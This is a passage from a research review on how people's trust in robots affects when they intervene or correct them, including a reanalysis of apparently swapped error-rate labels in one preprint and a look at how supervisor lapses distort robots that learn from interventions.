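Failures can change trust more than successes do, as in the memory task described earlier. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, point out that many models can't describe this because they use the same parameters for both. Their own model uses different parameters depending on whether performance is above or below a threshold. They fitted it to data from 51 people supervising a simulated team of search robots, and grouped people whose trust changed in similar ways. A robot could then use the model for a new supervisor's group instead of asking that person for many ratings.

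In that task, people intervened by changing how far apart the robots were. A wider formation searched faster but was less likely to confirm a survivor's position. A supervisor might therefore adjust the spacing because conditions had changed, while trusting the robots as much as before. A model that treated every adjustment as a sign of distrust would underestimate trust.

### Estimating trust every few seconds

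*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes a model intended to separate people's reasons for intervening. Xu and Gregory Dudek developed it for robots that follow a visible boundary, such as a road or coastline, with a supervisor who takes over the steering when necessary. Twenty-one robotics researchers supervised a simulated drone in ten sessions of about a minute each. They rated their trust after every session and regularly pressed a button during the flight to report whether it had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

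The model divides the flight into windows of a few seconds and represents trust as a number from 0 to 1. In each window, it predicts a range of possible trust levels from the robot's current performance and any change since the previous window. It then gives less weight to levels that don't fit what the person did. An intervention can result from low trust, a recent drop in trust, a personal tendency to take over, or an outside cause. An example of an outside cause is when the task required the drone to follow a different boundary and people had to take over. The model doesn't treat this as strong evidence of distrust.

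Xu fitted the model separately for each person. One participant's trust rose by 0.0064 in each three-second window in which the drone performed well. It fell by 0.0118 when the drone first failed and by another 0.0089 in each further window of failure. This person's trust would tend to rise over time if the drone performed well more than about 58% of the time.

If this participant's trust held steady at 0.80, the model would predict an intervention with a probability of 99.6%, but at 0.87 the probability would be only 0.4%. Trust seldom holds steady, though, and the model gives recent changes even more weight. A new failure makes an intervention almost certain, even from complete trust. While the drone is performing well, an intervention is likely only if trust is below about 0.43. The person's decision therefore depends much more on what the drone is doing now than on accumulated trust.

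For 72% of the windows in the last five sessions, the model correctly predicted whether this participant intervened. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the participant intervened, since always predicting no intervention could also score well for someone who seldom did. Across all participants, the typical error in predicting trust ratings was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 when each session was a single window. A simpler model fitted to all participants together had an error of 0.14, but it used outside information about the drone's performance that a robot wouldn't normally have. Each participant gave only five ratings for fitting the model and five for testing it.

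In the same data, people who intervened more reported less trust, but the number of failures the drone recorded was only weakly related to their trust ratings. This could mean that distrust caused interventions, or that people trusted the drone less because they had needed to correct it. Each participant flew the same routes twice, and Xu found that trust ratings differed significantly between the first and second flights but the rate of interventions did not. People seem to have responded similarly to the same situations even after their trust had changed.

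## The experiment in which a more competent robot was corrected sooner

In the table-clearing and shelf-picking experiments, people intervened less as they came to trust the robot. Wang and colleagues' experiment with the shape-placing arm seems to show the opposite, because people corrected a more reliable arm earlier in its motion. Wang and colleagues also reported that people missed a larger share of the less reliable arm's failures and made more needless corrections to the more reliable one. The timing result may be real, although the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The error results probably come from a labelling mistake, because the reported error rates contradict one another.

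### Motion that shows where the arm is going

Half of the 60 participants supervised the better arm, which would fail in 16 of its 64 placements if nobody intervened, and half supervised the worse arm, which would fail in 48. Wang and colleagues divided each half into three groups of ten, one for each type of arm movement (predictable, legible or illegible).

Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* explains the difference between predictable and legible motion through two inferences people make about a partner. When people know the partner's goal, they expect a certain movement, and predictable motion matches that expectation. When they see only the movement, they try to infer the goal, which legible motion makes clear early.

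A robot arm heading for the left of two neighbouring holes can move in a predictable, legible or illegible way. Predictable motion takes the efficient path, so an observer may not know which hole the arm is aiming for until it is nearly there. Legible motion swings the arm out to the left first, which takes a little longer but makes the right-hand hole an unlikely goal. Illegible motion makes the goal hard to tell. *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation* (Taylor, 2024) describes legible motion as using intentional inefficiencies to show where a robot is going.

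*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives a formula for legibility based on work by Dragan and colleagues. At each moment, the formula compares the length of the shortest path to a goal with the distance the arm has covered so far plus the shortest remaining distance to that goal. If all the goals were equally likely at the start, the probability of a goal is proportional to e^(−*d*), where *d* is the extra length of the arm's path.

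Suppose a red hole and a green hole are both 5 units from the start. After moving 2 units, the arm is 3.1 units from the red hole and 3.8 from the green one. If it continued to the red hole, its full path would be 0.1 units longer than the direct one. If it continued to the green hole, its path would be 0.8 units longer. The odds are e^0.7, or about 2 to 1, in favour of red. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole motion, with each moment weighted by the time remaining. In a ten-second motion, the probability after two seconds counts four times as much as the probability after eight.

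Legible motion should help a supervisor notice early that the arm is heading for a hole of the wrong colour. It helps much less when the arm is heading for a spot on the workbench just beside the right hole, because the paths to the two places are nearly the same until the end. This may be one reason Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of legibility on how accurately people predicted failures.

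### The reported reversal

Wang and colleagues reported that people corrected the better arm sooner, missed fewer of its failures and interrupted more of its successes. They had predicted the opposite for all three.

The table shows the timing results. The last row uses the divergence measure described earlier, where a smaller number means the arm had strayed less from a correct motion when the person stepped in.

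| Average at the moment of correction | Legible motion, better arm | Legible motion, worse arm | Predictable motion, better arm | Predictable motion, worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the motion began | 13.6 s | 14.8 s | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Share of the path left | 16% | 4% | 14% | 5% |
| Divergence from a correct motion | 0.0047 | 0.0075 | 0.0051 | 0.0078 |

All of these differences between the better and worse arm were statistically significant. The researchers reported no significant difference for illegible motion.

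They also reported that the missed correction rate was 2.8% for the better arm and 11.3% for the worse one, while the unnecessary correction rate was 9.8% for the better arm and 2.0% for the worse one. They explained these results with the expectation account described earlier, in which people give only the worse arm the benefit of the doubt.

### Error rates that contradict one another

The error rates above come from the preprint of the paper, and they can't all be right. A missed correction rate of 11.3% means that supervisors of the worse arm missed an average of about 5.4 of its 48 failures. The only other attempts they could leave uncorrected were the 16 that were going to succeed, so about 5.4 of at most 21.4 uncorrected attempts were failures. That makes the false omission rate at least 25%, but the preprint reports 4.1%.

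Averaging across people can't explain such a large gap. The average of people's individual rates could be below 25% if a few people missed most of the failures. But nobody can leave more than 64 attempts alone, so each person's false omission rate must be at least 48/64, or three-quarters, of their missed correction rate. The average false omission rate must then be at least 8.5%, more than twice the reported figure.

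The number of corrections also doesn't match the reported rates. Thirty people supervised each arm, so without intervention the better arm would have failed 480 times and succeeded 1,440 times in total, and the worse arm the reverse. Multiplying these totals by the reported rates gives the expected number of corrections.

| | Better arm | Worse arm |
|---|---|---|
| Missed correction rate, as reported | 2.8% | 11.3% |
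| Unnecessary correction rate, as reported | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| False omission rate, as reported | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| False omission rate, calculated from the first two rows | 1.0% | 25.7% |
| Corrections, calculated from the first two rows | 608 | 1,287 |
| Corrections in the researchers' analysis | 539 | 1,411 |

The researchers may have left some corrections out of their analysis. That could explain the lower count for the better arm, but not the count for the worse arm, which is 124 higher than the reported rates allow.

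A simple explanation is that the labels "missed correction rate" and "false omission rate" were swapped somewhere in the analysis. The missed correction rate would then be 7.1% for the better arm and 4.1% for the worse one, and the false omission rates would be 2.8% and 11.3%. These figures fit together well. For the worse arm, 4.1% of 48 failures is about two, and two missed failures among about 17 uncorrected attempts give a false omission rate of 11.6%. The same calculation for the better arm gives 2.5%.

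The other two labels were probably swapped too. With the new missed correction rates, people would have corrected about 446 of the better arm's failures and 1,381 of the worse arm's. That leaves about 93 needless corrections of the better arm and 30 of the worse one. Dividing these by each arm's number of coming successes gives unnecessary correction rates of 6.5% and 6.3%. If what Wang and colleagues called the false correction rate was really the unnecessary correction rate, this small difference would explain why they found no significant effect on it.

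The next table shows all four rates with both pairs of labels exchanged.

| | Better arm | Worse arm |
|---|---|---|
| Missed correction rate | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Unnecessary correction rate, calculated from the number of corrections | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| False omission rate | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| False correction rate | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The false correction rate for the better arm is given as 9.8%, but 93 of its 539 corrections were needless, which is about 17%. The 9.8% is an average of people's individual rates, and it would be lower than the overall share if a few people made most of the needless corrections. The standard deviation of 17 percentage points, nearly twice the average, suggests that people varied a lot.

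Alternatively, the labels for the two arms may have been swapped in the results for missed corrections and false omissions. The missed correction rate would then be 11.3% for the better arm and 2.8% for the worse one, which would also fit the reported false omission rates fairly well. However, the unnecessary correction rates of 9.8% and 2.0% would then give false correction rates of about 25% and 1%, and a difference that large would be hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant effect. Whichever labels were swapped, people missed a larger share of the better arm's failures, as Wang and colleagues had originally predicted.

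The reported missed correction rates can be right only if both the false omission rates and the unnecessary correction rates are wrong. The preprint contains other slips of this kind. Its text calls two different results the "false omission rate", but one of them refers to a chart of the false correction rate. In a table of follow-up analyses, some standard deviations are several times smaller than the ones next to them, as if they were standard errors.

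These recalculated rates are inferred from the preprint's figures, and Wang and colleagues have not confirmed them. Wang and colleagues also published the study at a 2025 conference on human-robot interaction, so the problem may be only in the preprint. But Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald describe the earlier study without mentioning a correction, and repeat that people intervene earlier and sometimes needlessly when a robot appears more competent.

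### Missing the first few failures

If the labels were swapped, the result for missed corrections supports the trust-based prediction, but only weakly. The difference between 7.1% and 4.1% has a p-value of 0.022, compared with less than 0.0001 for the difference Wang and colleagues thought they had found.

The difference also seems to come from the start of the session. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis without each person's first 4, 8, 16 or 32 attempts. With the labels exchanged and the first eight attempts left out, the missed correction rates are 4.0% for the better arm and 3.1% for the worse one, which is not a significant difference. In the second half of the session, the rates are 2.5% and 3.1%.

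The difference disappeared as the better arm's record got longer, but it should have grown if trust in that arm made people miss its failures. The attention account described earlier may explain why the long-run difference was so small, since people had nothing to do but watch the arm.

The early difference may come from people learning what a failure looks like. If failures were spread evenly through the session, the better arm would have had about two in the first eight attempts and the worse arm about six. The figures suggest that a typical supervisor missed about 0.6 early failures with the better arm and 0.7 with the worse arm. People may have missed about the same number of failures with either arm while they were learning, and the rate would be higher for the better arm only because it failed less often.

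Trust and high expectations should have affected the unnecessary correction rates in opposite ways, but the recalculated rates are nearly equal for the two arms, so they don't clearly support either theory. A larger share of the corrections to the better arm were unnecessary, but that would happen even if people judged both arms equally well, because the better arm made fewer mistakes.

### How strong is the evidence on timing?

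The timing results don't depend on these labels, but in analysing them Wang and colleagues treated 1,950 corrections from only 60 people as if each came from a different person. A cautious person who always steps in early contributes many early corrections, which the tests count as separate pieces of evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The effect on the results depends on how consistent people were. If lasting differences between people accounted for a fifth of the variation in correction times, the standard error of the difference between the two arms would rise from about 0.25 to 0.60 seconds in the groups that saw legible motion. The observed difference of 1.2 seconds would then narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. The difference in the share of the path left would probably still be significant, but not if lasting differences accounted for half of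 the variation.

The better arm's average timing may also depend heavily on needless corrections. Each group of ten people who supervised this arm saw it begin 160 attempts that would have failed without correction. The group that saw legible motion made 211 corrections, so at least 51 were needless. The group that saw predictable motion made 175, so at least 15 were needless, and the group that saw illegible motion made only 153. The groups that supervised the worse arm faced 480 failures each and made between 461 and 482 corrections, so nearly all of them could have been necessary.

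Wang and colleagues reported that people corrected the better arm sooner only for legible and predictable motion, where they must have made needless corrections. If the needless corrections came early in the motion, they would make the average correction earlier even if people corrected both arms' failures at the same point. They would probably also reduce the average divergence, because an arm heading for the right hole hasn't strayed from a correct motion.

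If people missed 7.1% of the better arm's failures with every kind of motion, about 62 of the 211 corrections with legible motion would be needless, and 26 of the 175 with predictable motion. For these needless corrections to explain the whole difference, they would have to come with an average of 44% of the path left for legible motion and 69% for predictable motion, assuming people corrected both arms' failures with about 4% or 5% left.

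Corrections that early seem to have been rare, but there may have been enough to account for the 88 needless ones estimated here. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald describe data from 120 participants, twice as many as in the preprint, in which 6.5% of the corrections came before the arm had covered 70% of its path. The same share of 1,950 corrections would be about 127. A handful of people could have made most of the needless corrections. Someone who corrected every attempt, for instance, would make 48 needless corrections of the better arm, almost as many as the minimum for the whole group that saw legible motion.

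Comparing only the attempts that were going to fail, and accounting for each person's usual timing, would show whether the better arm's record made people step in sooner. If the difference remained, the benefit-of-the-doubt explanation would be more convincing. But it would explain only how long people waited, because supervisors of the worse arm seem to have caught about 96% of its failures.

### Effort, fatigue and teaching

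Even if people did correct the better arm's failures sooner, they may have been saving effort instead of applying a higher standard. In the table-clearing and shelf-picking experiments, people mostly decided whether to take over before they had seen much of the robot's movement. They could also lose points, because the team earned nothing if they stepped in on an attempt that the robot would have completed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a corrected placement could still count as a success, so the main drawback of correcting the arm was the work of moving it.

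An early correction takes more work than a late one. The arm might head for the wrong hole if the person let go too soon, and according to Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, people usually held on until it was very close to the intended hole. Someone who stepped in early therefore had to guide it much further.

This matters more for someone who has to correct the arm often. With legible motion, people corrected the worse arm an average of 47 times and the better one 21 times. Based on when they stepped in, they would have guided the worse arm for the equivalent of about 2 full paths over the session and the better arm for about 3.4. If they had corrected the worse arm as early as the better one, they would have guided it for about 7.5 paths. A person who knows that the arm usually fails can save a lot of effort by waiting until it is close to the hole and then giving it a short push.

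Waiting to save effort would look like giving the arm the benefit of the doubt. But someone who gives it the benefit of the doubt waits because it might still succeed, while someone who is saving effort may already be sure that it will fail. The two explanations predict different behaviour if early and late corrections take equal effort, for example if the person presses a button to send the arm to the right hole. People who were saving effort would then have no reason to correct the worse arm later than the better one.

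Wang and colleagues measured effort as the force people applied to the arm's joints over the course of a correction. They compared it with precision, which is how close the person brought the arm to the correct position and angle. The correlations were positive but weak, ranging from 0.01 to 0.18 across the six groups, so how hard or how long people pushed barely predicted how precise their corrections were. These results don't show whether people delayed corrections to save effort, because they relate effort to precision, not timing.

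Fatigue could have added to the effect, since supervisors of the worse arm made more than twice as many corrections in a session of about an hour. If so, their corrections should have become slower as the session went on. Wang and colleagues compared error rates between the two halves of the session, but not timing. People missed more failures in the first half, so tiredness probably wasn't the main reason they missed them.

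Participants also believed they were teaching the arm, which gave them a reason to correct it even when it was about to succeed. A person might correct a slightly crooked placement to show the arm a better one, or step in early to show it which hole to aim for. An early or needless correction is then only weak evidence that the person thought the attempt would fail.

People's belief that they were teaching the robot could also have affected the two groups differently. Neither arm was learning, so a person supervising the worse one could correct it dozens of times and still see it fail on three attempts out of four. Some may have concluded that it wasn't learning and stopped trying to teach it. They would then have had no reason to step in before the last moment, when a correction took the least effort. The better arm usually succeeded, so people had less reason to doubt that it was learning.

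## Experiments on what people believe about a robot before and beyond its record

Wang and colleagues explained their results by what people expected of each arm, but those expectations came from the arm's own successes and failures. Other researchers have changed people's beliefs in other ways, such as describing the same robot in two ways, or have compared people who already knew more or less about robots. When the robot performs identically for everyone, its record can't explain why people treat it differently. Only a few of these experiments let people step in, and many show how beliefs affect attitudes or obedience instead.

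### What people hear beforehand

People seem to be happier with a robot when it is described modestly. In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) gave 24 people high or low expectations of a robot pet, either the dinosaur Pleo or the dog AIBO. Those given low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent, which supports the idea that people judge a robot against what they expected of it. However, the study measured only attitudes, and disappointment in a robot pet may not make anyone more likely to correct a robot at work.

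Short videos can also set expectations. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) reports two online studies, with 600 people in total, that used videos of robots in a restaurant. Some people saw a robot do its job perfectly, while others saw it misunderstand customers, behave rudely and shut down. In the second study, people then watched the robot fail at a new task, and the robot either explained the failure or didn't. Explanations improved people's opinions of Furhat, a talking head with an expressive projected face, especially when expectations were low. They made little difference for Pepper, a humanoid robot with a fixed face. Again, people could only watch and give ratings.

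An accurate description may be more useful to a supervisor than a flattering or modest one. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* summarises research in which operators who knew how reliable a system was tended to rely on it more appropriately, while uninformed operators formed unrealistic expectations.

But descriptions may lose their influence once people see a robot at work. *The Development of Overtrust*, the study with the pet-feeding robot, tested this with 110 people. Before the imaginary jungle trip, each person watched the robot prepare food either well or badly and read either enthusiastic or disappointed reviews. The robot then performed the same way for everyone.

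At first, average trust was 6.5 out of 10 among people who had seen the good demonstration and 3.5 among those who had seen the bad one. After a week of successful feeding, the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. The reviews had a smaller effect, which disappeared within a week. After the robot failed in the fourth week, the effect reversed, and people who had read the enthusiastic reviews trusted it less than those who had read the disappointed ones (3.0 compared with 3.9). That fits the expectation account, although this difference appeared only after a serious failure.

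The study also measured how often people checked on the robot. Each day, they chose between a safari and a boring drive to a village where they could find out whether the robot had fed their cat, and call for help if it hadn't. The average number of checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. Neither the demonstration nor the reviews significantly affected how often people checked. The robot then failed three days in a row, and 58% of the cats died because their owners went on safari on all three days.

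The average number of checks is misleading. People checked about 2.3 times a week on average, which would have saved every cat if each person had checked every third day. If everyone had checked at that rate but on random days, about 30% of the cats would have died. The actual share was almost twice as high, so some people probably checked often while many others hardly checked at all.

These checks are closer to monitoring than to correction, and people may have made fewer of them because they were bored with the drive. The stakes were also low, because the cat they could lose was imaginary. Still, the experiment suggests that a robot's recent record can quickly outweigh what people heard about it beforehand.

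### Who seems to be in control

People may also treat a robot differently if they think a person is controlling it. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, told 16 people that a Pepper robot was acting on its own and 17 that a human operator was controlling it. An experimenter controlled it in both cases. The robot asked people to show identification, pour water for a cat, play Sudoku and dance.

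People who believed the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere than people who believed a human was operating it, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other three aspects of trust or on any of the behaviours. The sincerity difference (p = 0.038) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four aspects. The people who believed there was a human operator were more conscientious, which could have affected how readily they did what the robot asked.

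The study was too small to rule out important effects on behaviour. For example, 13 of the 16 people in the autonomous group showed their identification, as did 12 of the other 17. The difference would have been significant only if no more than 7 of those 17 had done so.

Fallahi and colleagues measured whether people complied with requests, not whether they intervened. A belief about who is in control could matter more for intervention than for compliance. Someone who thinks a human operator is watching might leave a failure for the operator to fix, even if they don't trust the robot.

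### What the robot can do and what it is trying to do

A supervisor may believe that a robot is skilled but expect it to make choices they disagree with. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) separated these two beliefs in an online game with a simulated drone. In each round, people could let the drone choose which of two locations to fly to, or give up some points to choose for it.

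The drone had four versions. The more capable ones always succeeded in clear weather, 83% of the time in rain and 66% of the time in thunderstorms. The less capable ones succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. At each level of capability, one version took risks to reach more targets and the other preferred safer locations.

People played five rounds of a search task and saw the result of each. They then played three rounds each of a mapping task and a firefighting task without seeing the results. Throughout the game, they used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate the drone's capability, its willingness to take risks and their overall trust in it. The main results come from the 200 participants who believed they were working with a robot.

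People noticed how capable the drones were and how much risk they took. On average, they rated the more capable drones 52 for capability and the less capable ones 29. They rated the risk-taking drones 66 for taking risks and the cautious ones 42. Both beliefs predicted overall trust, but they had different effects on the decision to take over.

The next table shows this difference, calculated from the fitted models, for someone who rates the drone's capability at 50. The model predicts the trust rating from the person's beliefs about capability and risk.

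| | Person rates the drone's risk-taking at 20 | Person rates the drone's risk-taking at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted trust rating | 46 | 56 |
| Chance that a cautious person leaves the drone alone | 81% | 60% |
| Chance that a risk-seeking person leaves the drone alone | 48% | 77% |

This is why overall trust was not enough to predict the choice. When a cautious person believes that the drone takes risks, the models predict a higher trust rating but a lower chance of leaving the drone alone. The choice depends on whether the drone's aims seem to match the person's. The wording of the statement that people rated may have contributed to this result. It described the drone as trying to find more targets by choosing the riskier option, and some people may have agreed with it as a compliment.

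Xie and colleagues also compared their full model with simpler ones, using Akaike's information criterion. A model with only overall trust scored 82 points worse than the full model, a very large difference. Leaving out beliefs about the drone's intentions worsened the score by 84 points, and leaving out beliefs about its capability worsened it by 39. Leaving out the part of overall trust that these two beliefs didn't explain worsened the score by 37 points, so overall trust still contained some useful information.

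The researchers told another 200 people that a human player was choosing the drone's destination, although the same software was choosing it. These people reported more trust than those who believed they were working with a robot, but did not leave the drone alone significantly more often. The experiment therefore found two cases in which trust ratings changed without a matching change in behaviour.

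Unlike most of the studies in this section, this one measured interventions. But people decided whether to take over before the drone set off, so the results don't show when someone would correct a robot that was already moving. The game may also have exaggerated the importance of the drone's intentions. Taking over meant choosing the destination, so people had little reason to pay for it if they expected the drone to choose the one they wanted. They also had to predict the drone's choice just before they decided, which would have brought its intentions to mind.

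People usually agree on what a shape-sorting robot arm should do, such as put the red square in the red hole. A supervisor then needs to work out where the arm is heading, which legible motion makes easier. Intentions in Xie and colleagues' sense matter more for robots that have to balance speed against safety, such as cars.

### From one task to another

A robot's record in one task affects how much people trust it with other tasks, but it affects some more than others. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 32 people to rate their trust in a robot for several tasks before and after they watched it do two of them. One robot picked up household objects and moved around a room. The other was a simulated self-driving car that parked and drove through junctions. Each person saw either two successes or two failures.

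Trust changed most for tasks similar to the ones people had watched. With the household robot, trust in the observed task differed from trust in another task of the same kind by an average of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, and from trust in a task of the other kind by 1.78 points. People who had just watched the robot pick up a bottle therefore trusted it a lot to pick up a can, but less to find its way to the door.

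Trust also depended on how difficult the tasks were. People who saw the robot succeed at a hard task usually trusted it with easier ones, but success at an easy task raised their trust in harder ones much less. The pattern seemed to reverse after failures, though the evidence for this was weaker. One participant, for example, doubted that the robot could follow a moving person because it had failed to get around a stationary object.

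In the table-clearing experiment, the arm left the glass until last. That order depended on trust carrying over from easier objects to a harder one, which is a weaker effect than the reverse.

Soh and colleagues built models in which a person's trust in a robot varies by task. In one of them, every task has a position in an abstract space, with similar tasks close together. When a person sees the robot do its first task, their estimate of its ability at another task changes by e^(−*d*²) times the change for the task they saw, where *d* is the distance between the two tasks. Suppose a success with a bottle raises the estimate for bottles by 1. The estimate for a can, at a distance of 0.5, would rise by 0.78, and the estimate for following a person, at a distance of 2, by 0.02. Hard tasks can start with lower estimates, so people need more evidence before they trust the robot with them.

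These models predicted people's trust in new tasks better than models that treat trust as a single number. Scores from a general trust questionnaire had the same limitation. They correlated at 0.93 or higher with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the observed ones, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of a different kind.

The study measured trust ratings and gave people no way to intervene. If people act on these ratings, they should intervene more at first when a robot takes on a new kind of work, even if it has a good record on other work. An overall success rate would then poorly predict when people step in.

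### A robot that pays attention

Friendly behaviour may partly make up for a bad record. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students take turns with a robot dog searching for cubes that would help them decipher a code. The dog kept finding useful cubes for half of the students but found only one for the rest. In each half, the dog either followed the student and reacted to their finds, including with a happy dance, or waited in place and ignored them.

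The students then did nine puzzles in which they had to choose the missing shape in a pattern. Before they answered each one, the dog pointed out an answer, and five of its answers were wrong. The researchers counted how often students chose the same wrong answers.

Students whose dog had been bad at finding cubes followed its wrong answers more often if it had been attentive. They did so about as often as students whose dog had searched well, for whom attentiveness made little difference. Ratings of trust in the dog's ability had the same pattern. In interviews, 68% of the students with an attentive but incompetent dog described high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those with an inattentive, incompetent one. Some said that the dog made mistakes just as they did.

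The evidence is stronger for the ratings than for the behaviour. The main follow-up comparison of how often students copied wrong answers had a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Each group also had only about 20 students, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that attentiveness fully made up for a bad record.

The dog's searching may have had little effect on the puzzles because the two tasks were so different. Soh and colleagues found that a robot's performance on one task has less influence on people's trust in it for a different kind of task. Students might have been less forgiving if the attentive dog had kept searching for cubes.

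Manor and colleagues measured whether people accepted bad advice, and the students could not stop or correct the dog. People might give an attentive robot arm the same benefit of the doubt, but its supervisor would see whenever a shape was heading for the wrong hole. Sympathy could also lead people to help a struggling robot sooner.

### How experience changes when people step in

Experience gives people beliefs about a robot before they see it work on a particular day. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared how 27 people with different amounts of experience supervised a simulated robot exploring four sets of tunnels. In each set, people could intervene once by marking a place on the map for the robot to go. Everyone watched the same recording until they intervened, so the robot's behaviour can't explain the differences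 between them. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnels the robot would explore.

The researchers built a failure into each scenario and measured when people stepped in relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck at that point for ten seconds.

| | Novices | Intermediate | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Cues they described | The robot stopped, came close to a wall or went back over its path | The robot stayed stuck after they had given it time to recover | The robot was exploring inefficiently after a fair chance to sort itself out |
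| When they stepped in | Earliest | Later, closer to the failure | Later, closer to the failure |
| Average confidence in their interventions, out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Area explored, compared with the robot alone | No significant difference | Larger | Larger |

One intermediate participant gave the robot 10 to 20 seconds to free itself from a wall, because it sometimes managed to in that time. A novice may assume that a stationary robot has failed, while someone who has seen it recover waits longer before deciding that. Even the longer wait was not always enough. One experienced participant said after intervening that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

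Interventions sometimes made things worse. In one scenario, novices and intermediate participants sent the robot into a narrow tunnel without recognising the danger. In another, the robot explored more by itself than with people's help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this mistake. The robot looked busy, so the obvious signs that novices relied on would not have revealed the problem.

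Novices were also the most confident group, although their interventions brought no clear benefit. If people compare their own ability with the robot's, as the self-confidence account suggests, a novice who overestimates their own judgement could take over from a robot that is doing better than they would. But Jiang and colleagues had confidence ratings from only 19 of the 27 participants.

The differences in timing are also less certain than they look. The statistical test appears to treat the 108 interventions as coming from different people, and the experienced group had only five people. Participants could intervene only once per scenario, which gave them a reason to wait, and experienced participants may have understood this better. In ordinary work, an operator could step in early and correct the robot again later.

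The researchers measured interventions but not trust. Experienced participants may have waited because they trusted the robot more, or because they were better at telling a harmless pause from a real failure. If the second explanation is right, training people to recognise failures could reduce unnecessary interventions without changing how much they trust the robot.

Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. If it asks, people don't have to judge from a distance whether it is stuck. But the robot can ask only about failures it can detect, so it won't ask if it takes the wrong tunnel without detecting the mistake.

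### A single stop button

Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, tried to make it easier for people to report failures that a robot misses. In a simulated restaurant, a robot that took orders and served customers sometimes misheard an order or picked up the wrong item. Customers could press a button on a tablet to report a problem without explaining it. A language model then used the order and the robot's actions so far to work out the likely mistake and make a new plan.

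The robot succeeded in 21 of 38 trials (55%) without the button and in 43 of 50 (86%) with it. But customers pressed the button in only eight trials. The other 35 successes needed no help, so the robot would have succeeded about 70% of the time even if nobody had pressed it. The button therefore seems to account for about 16 points of the 31-point difference. The rest may be due to chance or to differences between the two sessions, which had different participants.

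The same figures give a rough idea of how well customers supervised the robot. If all eight presses prevented a failure, the robot would have failed in 15 trials without help, and customers missed seven of them. This missed correction rate of 47% is far higher than in Wang and colleagues' experiment with the robot arm. The false omission rate was 17%, because seven of the 42 trials that customers left alone ended in failure. Customers apparently made no unnecessary corrections, so their only errors were failures to step in.

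Making it easy to intervene doesn't help people who can't tell that the robot is failing. Some customers didn't notice the mistake, and others, especially primary school children, tended not to press the button even when the robot failed. Children found it harder than adults to understand what the robot would do next, rating this 3.5 out of 5 compared with the adults' 4.1. Terashima and colleagues suggest that the children struggled to judge when to press the button. A robot carrying the wrong drink may look the same as one carrying the right drink until it reaches the table. Customers also took part in groups, so some may have waited for someone else to act.

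The researchers expect that people would catch even fewer failures in a real restaurant, where they wouldn't watch the robot so closely. They suggest showing the robot's current state in a way people can understand at a glance. For example, a screen showing the order as the robot understood it would let a customer spot a misheard drink before the robot fetches it.

The study measured interventions and feelings about the robot, but not trust. Anxiety averaged 3.1 out of 5 among people without the button and 2.2 among those with it, although over 90% of those with the button never pressed it. The higher success rate could explain some of this difference. But people may also feel calmer because they know they can stop the robot, so a relaxed supervisor who seldom intervenes doesn't necessarily expect it to succeed.

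## Records of people correcting robots that learn

In most of the experiments described so far, an intervention affected only the attempt in which it happened. When a robot learns from its supervisor, every intervention also becomes training data, as does every moment when the person does nothing. If people step in less because they trust the robot or are looking elsewhere, that changes what the robot learns.

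### What a robot learns when nobody steps in

A robot's policy is the rule that determines its next action. One way to improve a policy is to train it to copy what people do after they take over. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that a robot trained this way may learn to recover from mistakes without learning to avoid them.

Other methods also use the decision to step in. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats both stepping in and not stepping in as feedback. In *RLIF* (2023), the robot receives a penalty only when a person intervenes. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, which gives half of the total weight in training to actions people took while intervening. It gives no weight to the robot's last 15 actions before each intervention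 (about two seconds) and keeps the robot's other actions as examples to copy.

These methods treat a correction as a sign that the robot was doing something wrong, and the absence of one as approval. The table uses an invented example to show how growing trust could make these inferences wrong. A robot makes 100 attempts early in training and 100 more after it has improved. The supervisor makes no needless corrections, but misses 10% of the failures early on and 60% later, when they trust the robot more and watch it less.

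| | Early in training | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that were going to fail | 30 | 15 |
| Failures the person corrected | 27 | 6 |
| Failures the person left alone | 3 | 9 |
| All attempts the person left alone | 73 | 94 |
| False omission rate | 4.1% | 9.6% |

The robot fails half as often, but three times as many failures end up among the approved examples. Interventions fall by 78%, so someone who counted only interventions would greatly overestimate the robot's improvement.

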